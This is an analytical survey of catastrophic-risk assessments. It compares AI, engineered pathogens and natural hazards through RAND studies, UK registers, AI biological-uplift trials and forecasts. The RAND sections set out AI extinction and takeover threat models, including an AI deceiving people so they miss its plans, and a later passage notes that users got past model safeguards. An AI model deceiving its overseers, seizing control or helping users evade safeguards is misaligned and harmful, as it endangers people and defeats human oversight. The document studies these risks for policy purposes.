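The British government's chief scientific adviser devoted the 2014 annual report to innovation and risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the report's volume of evidence, discusses engineered pathogens and AI and includes a case study on geoengineering. Its examples do not include nanotechnology. The volume states that its chapters, which came from outside contributors, do not represent government policy.

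Beckstead and Ord first argue that technology is a bigger threat than nature. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

so the true risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus* lasted 18,000 centuries, which by the same reasoning makes even 1 in 5,000 look too high. (They give the chance of surviving that long as under 2%, though it comes to 2.7%.) One weakness is that a species which had died out would have nobody left to do the calculation. Beckstead and Ord also mention that the median mammal species lasts about 2.2 million years, and that evidence doesn't depend on our own survival.

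Nuclear weapons have no comparable record of safety. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord doubt that humanity could survive 500 centuries of such technology, let alone 5,000. Their comparison shows that the two kinds of risk differ greatly, but it can't show how pathogens compare with AI, since neither has a long history.

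Beckstead and Ord based their assessment of pathogens on laboratory results and on how widely the necessary skills might spread. They thought that within a few decades a single undetected terrorist group might be able to make and release an engineered disease, and that control would be much harder than for nuclear weapons.

Beckstead and Ord had to weigh conflicting expert opinions on AI. Müller and Bostrom approached the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and the 29 who replied gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", on the scale of an existential catastrophe. A panel of about 20 leading researchers that met in 2009 was skeptical of any large-scale loss of control. Beckstead and Ord point out that few people answered the survey and that building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. They also criticize the panel for giving no reasons for its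 confidence and inviting nobody who was worried.

These assessments conclude that nobody can rule out a real risk from AI, and that governments should include it when they scan for future dangers. That is enough to justify research, which is cheap. But the same conclusion would hold if the risk were very small, so it doesn't help governments decide how to divide a budget between AI and pathogens.

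The case study, by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, more usefully compares technologies by how hard it is to refrain from using them. A country can choose not to use geoengineering, and for now this may be the default. Short-term benefits and commercial pressure make it hard to hold back from some other dangerous technologies, so the practical task is to steer their development. AI fits that description well, given how much companies now spend on it.

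### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of the gravest dangers. The law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). This is narrower than Bostrom's definition. The department turned to the research organization RAND, whose *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards.

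| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | "Increasing", but with little confidence | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Increasing | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Increasing, though medical advances may offset this | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
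| Severe climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Increasing | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Constant or decreasing | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Constant | Clear that they happen, weaker on timing and global effects |

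Congress chose the six hazards and did not include nanotechnology. The omission therefore reflects what worried legislators in 2022, rather than a finding by RAND that molecular machines are harmless.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. For several hazards, the evidence is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. The hazards also arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They prefer storylines, which trace how each disaster might unfold. A storyline can separate what scientists understand about the process from what they don't, and it shows where someone could intervene.

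Comparing risk estimates can mislead when they measure different outcomes. RAND's figure of one supereruption every 15,000 years is a risk of about 0.7% per century, seven times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. But most of humanity might survive a supereruption, whereas Ord's estimate is for the end of humanity's prospects. Leaving out probabilities avoids this confusion, but officials still have to decide how much to spend on each hazard. Without estimates in the assessment, they will probably rely on their own rough guesses, which nobody else can check.

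The trend for AI is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. Willis and colleagues list the risk as increasing because the technology is advancing and more of society is adopting it, but elsewhere they write that the uncertainty is too large to judge the change with any confidence. They explain that low confidence means their present understanding could easily turn out to be wrong, not that the probability is low.

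Engineered pathogens fall under pandemics, alongside influenza, but the evidence on them is closer in quality to the evidence on AI. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little basis for estimating the risk of a deliberate release or a laboratory accident. They expect advances in biotechnology to make biological weapons easier to create but also to improve vaccines and the detection of outbreaks, so they are unsure how much the total risk from pandemics is rising.

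Willis and colleagues give AI its own chapter but mostly treat it as something that makes other dangers worse. It could help people cause a pandemic, or increase the chance of nuclear war if commanders rely on it too heavily. Adding separate totals for AI and pandemics would therefore count some disasters twice. They also mention dangers from AI itself, such as people losing their power to make decisions.

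The assessment also lists measures for each hazard. For pandemics, these include faster development of treatments and vaccines once an outbreak begins. For recovery from an AI catastrophe, the entry is "not applicable", because nobody knows what the catastrophe would look like. The Oxford survey's respondents apparently expected no survivors, but if the only problem is not knowing what form the catastrophe would take, some general preparations could still help. For example, stored food would be as useful after an AI-caused collapse of the power grid as after a volcanic winter.

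### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND returned to AI in May 2025 with the study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they ignored disasters that would leave survivors able to rebuild the species.

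The team looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch every warhead, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer still expects such a war to be cataclysmic.

*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), published by The Sociable, reports that RAND researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely route to human extinction, and would not rule it out. They thought a pandemic could in principle kill almost everyone, but that isolated communities would be a serious obstacle, because people would cut themselves off once they understood the danger. An AI would have to find and kill these survivors by some other means.

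They judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move toward the poles. But they called deliberately heating the planet with much stronger greenhouse gases a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to their hypothesis. This would require huge industrial production without anyone stopping it, and they were unsure what an AI would contribute that people could not do themselves.

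Whatever the route, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it

In a fault tree, these four would go under an AND gate, since the plan fails if any is missing. The need to operate without people is a large obstacle today. Power stations and data centers depend on human workers, so an AI that killed most of them would probably cause its own shutdown before it reached the survivors. Better robots would weaken this protection. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

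The three routes would go under an OR gate, which treats each as sufficient on its own, but one method might also kill the people another had missed. The team acknowledged this, and also that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Judging each route separately therefore understates the danger from an opponent who could use several.

The hypothesis was also hard to refute, because a scenario had to be *conclusively* an extinction threat to count against it, and few predictions about technology that does not exist yet could meet that standard. The study is good evidence that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about and that people would have many chances to interfere. It is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely, because the researchers did not estimate how likely anyone is to build a system with the four capabilities.

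Another problem is the requirement that an AI must intend to kill people. The team argued that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right. But those scenarios leave out extinction as a side effect, as in Barrett and Baum's example of an AI that hoards the world's resources to play better chess. Such a system would not need to hunt for survivors if its activities left them nothing to live on.

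Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and a catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance, and researching AI safety. Most of these measures would also protect against harm caused by humans, so they are worthwhile even if he has misjudged AI.

### Taking control before causing extinction

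The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND had studied the wrong event. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI might likewise take control with little killing, and it would then have unlimited time to cause extinction by any method. The group also saw no reason why an AI more intelligent than its opponents would limit itself to the three methods that RAND examined.

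The disagreement is easier to see if one splits the risk in two:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(extinction without takeover)

RAND's findings mostly concern the last term. An AI that already ruled the world would not need to hide what its factories were making. It could wait until robots had replaced human workers, and isolated communities would have no outside help. Three of the four capabilities would then be much easier to acquire or no longer necessary. Only the objective would be unaffected. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat RAND's study as an estimate of the whole risk.

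The Observatory's argument does not show that the overall risk is high. It still depends on P(takeover), and an AI would need physical power and human cooperation to take over. The example of Rotterdam offers little support here, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and most of them expected to live under the occupation. People who believed that surrender meant extermination would have more reason to keep fighting.

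Unlimited time also matters less if the AI has no reason to kill people or to protect them, because the danger would then build up slowly. Suppose that after a takeover the AI had a 0.1% chance each year of doing something that wiped out humanity. The chance of extinction would be about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls and that people never regain control, though they might within a thousand years.

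In RAND's 2025 study, a takeover that left everyone alive would not count as a failure. Under Bostrom's definition, it could be an existential catastrophe as soon as it happened, if it permanently ended humanity's ability to shape its own future. In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not a catastrophe in itself, but they acknowledge that others would disagree. Much of the dispute between RAND and the Observatory is about which outcome to assess, and research on pathogens or warheads could not resolve that question.

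RAND has also used exercises to prepare officials for an AGI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, in *Infinite Potential*, report on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, cover "Viral Uplift", a scenario about advanced AI and biology. They propose that the US government monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, improve its early warning of outbreaks, and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody is responsible for a decision, but it provides little evidence about whether the crisis will happen.

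### Risk registers and the International AI Safety Report

Some governments publish lists of the emergencies they prepare for. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a larger security assessment, covers the likelihood and impact of a broad range of risks. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* counts 95 risks in the updated register, up from 89 in 2025. Defence Online (2026) reports that the additions include several cyber threats and interference in British democracy, and describes AI as accelerating the spread and sophistication of cyber attacks.

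Since 2023 the UK's National Risk Register has separated chronic risks, including AI and climate change, from emergencies. The government made this change on the advice of the Royal Academy of Engineering, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register*. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate analysis of medium- and long-term challenges covered it. He did not promise to include the scenarios.

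Pandemics get more prominent treatment than AI. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights six risks, beginning with a pandemic of an unknown "disease X", and AI is not among them. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) considers respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest threat to the country's health security over the next five years. Le Net (2026) reports in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or new coronavirus pandemic in that period above 25%.

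That works out at more than 5.6% a year, far above any of the tournament's figures for pathogens. But it covers any pandemic of those two kinds, including a mild one, whereas the tournament asked about the deaths of 1% or 10% of humanity. Emergency planners also have good reason to give more attention to a pandemic that may arrive within five years than to a loss of control over AI that may never happen. The registers therefore don't show that the British government considers AI less dangerous in the long run. However, a separate category for chronic risks has a practical disadvantage, because officials would need an emergency plan rather than an analysis of long-term trends if people suddenly lost control of an AI system.

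The International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, compares the dangers of AI with one another but does not rank AI against natural hazards. It classifies help with biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. A pandemic engineered with advice from an AI system would count as AI misuse in that report, as a pandemic in RAND's 2024 assessment, and possibly as a terrorist incident in the British register.

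## Experiments and forecasts on AI as a source of biological risk

The Oxford survey of 2008, Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks and Ord's table all list AI and engineered pathogens as separate risks. Newer studies examine how much AI changes the chance of a human-caused epidemic, whether from an attack or an accident. Many of them measure "uplift", the increase in what people can do with access to an AI system. Researchers can test this by giving one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing the results, whereas they cannot run a trial of superintelligence.

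### General models and design tools

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mostly from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot for someone who knows little biology. They might increase what Sotos called N, the number of people able to cause an epidemic. Biological design tools learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones, usually for a specialist who can judge the output. These tools might make it possible to build a pathogen worse than any in nature.

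In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported that a model trained on genetic sequences had generated working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, doubts that the viruses were very new. The post compares the work to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem, asking it for a poem with the same plot and opening line, and then announcing that it can write poetry.

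General models have also started to do design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that the company's general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Proteins that bind to a target are mainly useful for making drugs and are far from being pathogens. But it is no longer safe to assume that novices will have only chatbots while specialists have the design tools. In June 2026, the biosecurity organization SecureBio had already found that an earlier OpenAI model was good at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein-design work (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

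### The 2025 forecast

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

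| Assumption | Median expert's chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The second and third rows are hard to reconcile, because an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza should be more alarming than one that did well on a test. The gap of a quarter of a point may be noise, since the medians come from different questions and a small sample. Even so, the experts apparently gave a test score about as much weight as a demonstrated ability to help non-experts make the virus.

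The safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. AI companies would have to stop users from "jailbreaking" their models, meaning tricking them into answering dangerous requests, and the law would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the leading models would also have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and strip out its protections. Several companies now publish capable models for anyone to download, so the 0.4% applies only under stricter rules than today's.

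AI met the virology test condition almost at once. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. A model SecureBio has tested since then scored higher than any before it.

It does not follow that the risk is now 1.5%. Treat the medians as one person's beliefs, and let p be the chance that person gave to AI passing the test in time, and r the risk if it did not pass. Then

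0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r cannot be negative, p can be at most 20%. Consistent respondents therefore thought the result unlikely, and on hearing of it could either raise their estimate of the risk to 1.5% or decide that the test had been a poor guide to danger. A later survey suggests the second reaction was common. A few months after o3 passed, the institute asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was again 0.3%. Most of them had not taken the first survey, and some may not have known about o3, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible.

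### Written tests with and without AI

In an early trial, researchers at RAND had teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that the trial had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

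Later models helped much more with written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

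The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were probably not getting as much from the models as they could have. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### The laboratory trial

An AI model's correct answers to biology questions do not show that it can help a person do laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether models give such help in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use only the internet, while the 77 in the other could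 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before the assignment, then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The virus was harmless and cannot replicate unaided.

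Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI models. It also breaks the results down by task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
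| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row is weak evidence either way. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. The pooled analysis suggests that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial would probably have detected a tripling of a novice's chances but could easily have missed a 50% increase.

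Hong and colleagues also found other signs that the models helped modestly. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants with models grew less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

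The trial could overstate or understate what real attackers could do with AI. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. But in reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that outsiders could build tools that make a model more useful. The author still concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. Trials also struggle to keep up with new models. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running.

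### Hands or advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the result. Sixty of the people with models reached the planning stage of one task, a stage that needs only a computer. By their final attempt, just 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The more obvious explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, in this case manual skill that text conveys badly, but if that were the only cause, better models would make little difference.

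Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others would have failed anyway, so 41% is the most that better advice could be expected to achieve. But 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and call inexperience a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed cell culture, which experts had thought depended on hands-on teaching. But being able to do one task is not close to being able to do all three, and about 94% of the participants did not complete all three.

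### Who predicted the trial, and what they changed

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the outcome.

| Complete all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
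|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate, followed by those of the biosecurity experts. The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

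In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but here nearly everyone overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because models improved faster than forecasters expected, while test scores predicted practical help less well than they had assumed.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small compared with the original disagreement, in which the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed considerably in the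 second survey, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved toward the group's view.

The institute also asked forecasters what a future trial would have to find to cause alarm. If 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, against 5% without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double the estimated risk. This makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive and materials, and because the forecast includes accidents in professional laboratories, which don't involve novices. Forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate of novices with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from errors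 that newer models avoid.

### GovAI's model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, uses historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the risk from lone attackers. If AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, GovAI estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It puts the resulting harm at 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

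Nobody expects 12,000 deaths in a typical year. The figure averages a great many years without an attack and a few terrible ones. Dividing it by the increase in probability gives the average toll the model assumes for each extra epidemic:

12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, all with wide uncertainty. The result also resembles the 2025 forecast, but the two are not independent, since GovAI thanks Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute for help with a forecasting survey. They also differ in scope, as GovAI's starting figure of 0.15% covers only lone attackers, while the experts' 0.3% covers every human cause. If both figures are right, lone attackers account for about half of the present risk, and states, organized groups and laboratory accidents together account for the other half.

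Active Site's trial found no sign of the 10-point gain that GovAI assumed, since novices with models did slightly worse on the main measure than those without. But at the top of the confidence interval, novices with models would be 2.62 times as likely to succeed, with a success rate of about 17% instead of 6.6%. The trial therefore cannot quite exclude a 10-point gain, even on a virus that is easier to make than influenza.

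### Newer trials

Two more trials from 2026 again used written plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people with a little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some planned without a model and then revised the plan with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. Some of the model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. It neither established nor ruled out a benefit for biological weapons.

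Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new AI model, Beam, with a rival model called Kimi K3, using ten novices for each. On a written planning task, the mean score was 0.4 for people with Beam and 6.6 for people with Kimi K3. The median was zero in both groups. Only one person with Beam and two with Kimi K3 scored above zero, so the apparently large difference depends on three people. The trial also addressed a narrower question than the others did, namely whether releasing Beam would add to what an existing model already offers. It had no internet-only group, so it cannot show whether either model helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

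*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing the fourfold gain on written problems with the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, because the studies are so different. It also argues that uplift depends on who receives it. Someone working alone gains information but still lacks skill, whereas an organized group can pool its members' skills to use the same information. A state program may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, yet a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a beginner. Some written trials have included experts, but the published laboratory trials have studied novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define, so there is little evidence about how much AI would help the most capable people in a laboratory.

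### From one year to 75

The forecasts give a risk for a single year, while most of the published rankings cover a century or the period to 2100. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 75 years, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would give these totals:

| Source of the yearly figure | Yearly risk | Risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, lone attackers, before the assumed uplift | 0.15% | 11% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | 0.2% | 14% |
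| Williams and colleagues, no assumption about AI | 0.3% | 20% |
| GovAI, lone attackers, with the assumed uplift | 1.0% | 53% |
| Williams and colleagues, if AI matches the top virologists | 1.5% | 68% |

The rate will almost certainly not stay constant. Williams and colleagues asked only about 2028, when the models in use will be far better than those of 2025 and some countries may have begun to screen DNA orders. Vaccines and outbreak detection may also improve. The years are not independent either, because one successful attack would probably lead governments to impose controls they had resisted, and might also inspire imitators. If the annual risk were 1.5% for ten years and safeguards then cut it to 0.3% for the other 65, the total would be 29%, less than half of the 68% in the table.

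These percentages describe a much smaller event than Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics, so the figures can't be compared directly. Seasonal influenza kills more than 100,000 people in an ordinary year. The death of 10% of humanity would be more than 8,000 times that number, and even the average toll in GovAI's model is less than 0.02% of the world's population. Converting one risk into the other requires the chance that an epidemic that has killed 100,000 people goes on to kill hundreds of millions, which none of these studies estimates. If that chance were one in a hundred, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a yearly risk of 1.5% would become 0.015%, or about 1.1% over 75 years. At one in a thousand, the 75-year risk would be 0.11%. Extinction would be less likely still, since RAND's researchers thought isolated communities would be a serious obstacle to it.

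In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast among biological risk experts was that no biological attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.3% should forecast the same, because that risk adds up to only about 7% over the 23 years from 2028 to 2050.

### Which row the deaths belong in

A ranking can count a pandemic engineered with AI's help under AI, biotechnology or both, and the choice can change the order. In a hypothetical example, the risk of a global catastrophe this century is 2% from AI without any pathogen, 1.5% from pathogens engineered without AI's help, and 1% from pathogens engineered with it. For simplicity, the example assumes that at most one of these happens.

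| Where the AI-assisted pandemics count | AI | Engineered pathogens | Sum of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under engineered pathogens | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Under AI | 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Under both | 3% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

Engineered pathogens rank first in the top row and AI ranks first in the other two, even though the underlying risks are the same in all three. Counting AI-assisted pandemics twice also overstates the total by a percentage point. The older surveys did not tell respondents which counting rule to use, so one person may have included them in the figure for AI while another left them out. This could explain some of the disagreement between published estimates, but nobody can now work out how much.

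One rule would attribute to AI only the disasters that would not have happened without it. On the 2025 forecast, AI would be responsible for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk. On Parry and colleagues' question about a fivefold gain in skill, it would be responsible for 0.4 of the 0.7 points, or 57%. A looser rule would count every disaster in which somebody used AI at some stage. As more people use AI for ordinary work, nearly all disasters would come to count as AI disasters, and almost none would be left in the row for biotechnology, even if biotechnology were no safer.

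Neither rule accounts well for AI's benefits. If a model helps develop a vaccine that stops an outbreak, the risk from pathogens falls, but a list of dangers has nowhere to record AI's contribution. None of the trials measured how much AI helps people prevent or stop an epidemic, so even a perfect estimate of how much it helps attackers would not give its overall effect on biological risk.

Separate rows also make it harder to decide what to fund. The safeguards Williams and colleagues considered included protections on AI models and screening of DNA orders. A government that budgets by row would assign the first to AI safety and the second to biosecurity, and might fund only the one whose row ranked higher. But the experts' forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both in place, and an attacker who gets past a model's refusals still has to get past the DNA seller's screening.

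## Historical cases used as precedents for AGI

Scholars look to earlier scares about nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology for evidence of whether people will hold back from a dangerous technology in time, which trials and forecasts of its danger can't show. Katja Grace, who also surveys AI researchers, wrote two long case studies in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They address the concern that AI safety work seems to have few successful precedents, because it means trying to prevent a novel danger years in advance with little feedback.

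### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, and if each fusion caused more, the reaction would spread around the planet. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. New calculations soon convinced Teller and his colleagues that this could not happen, and they tested the first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945.

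The document usually cited for this, a secret report numbered LA-602, dates from August 1946, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose, mainly as radiation. The fire could spread only if this ratio fell below 1:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

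They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Even then, the ratio fell no lower than about 1.6, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, which would have required a far larger bomb than any then planned. They conceded a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable". Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out the danger much more firmly in 1979.

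The wartime check reassures Ord less than it does most people who tell the story. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people checking the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He would have had a second team repeat the analysis independently and another team argue against the test. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

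Allowing for such mistakes changes how one should read a very small calculated risk:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Castle Bravo is a slightly unfair comparison, since its designers were making a best estimate, while LA-602 erred heavily on the side of overstating the danger. But a threefold error would have exceeded LA-602's narrowest margin.

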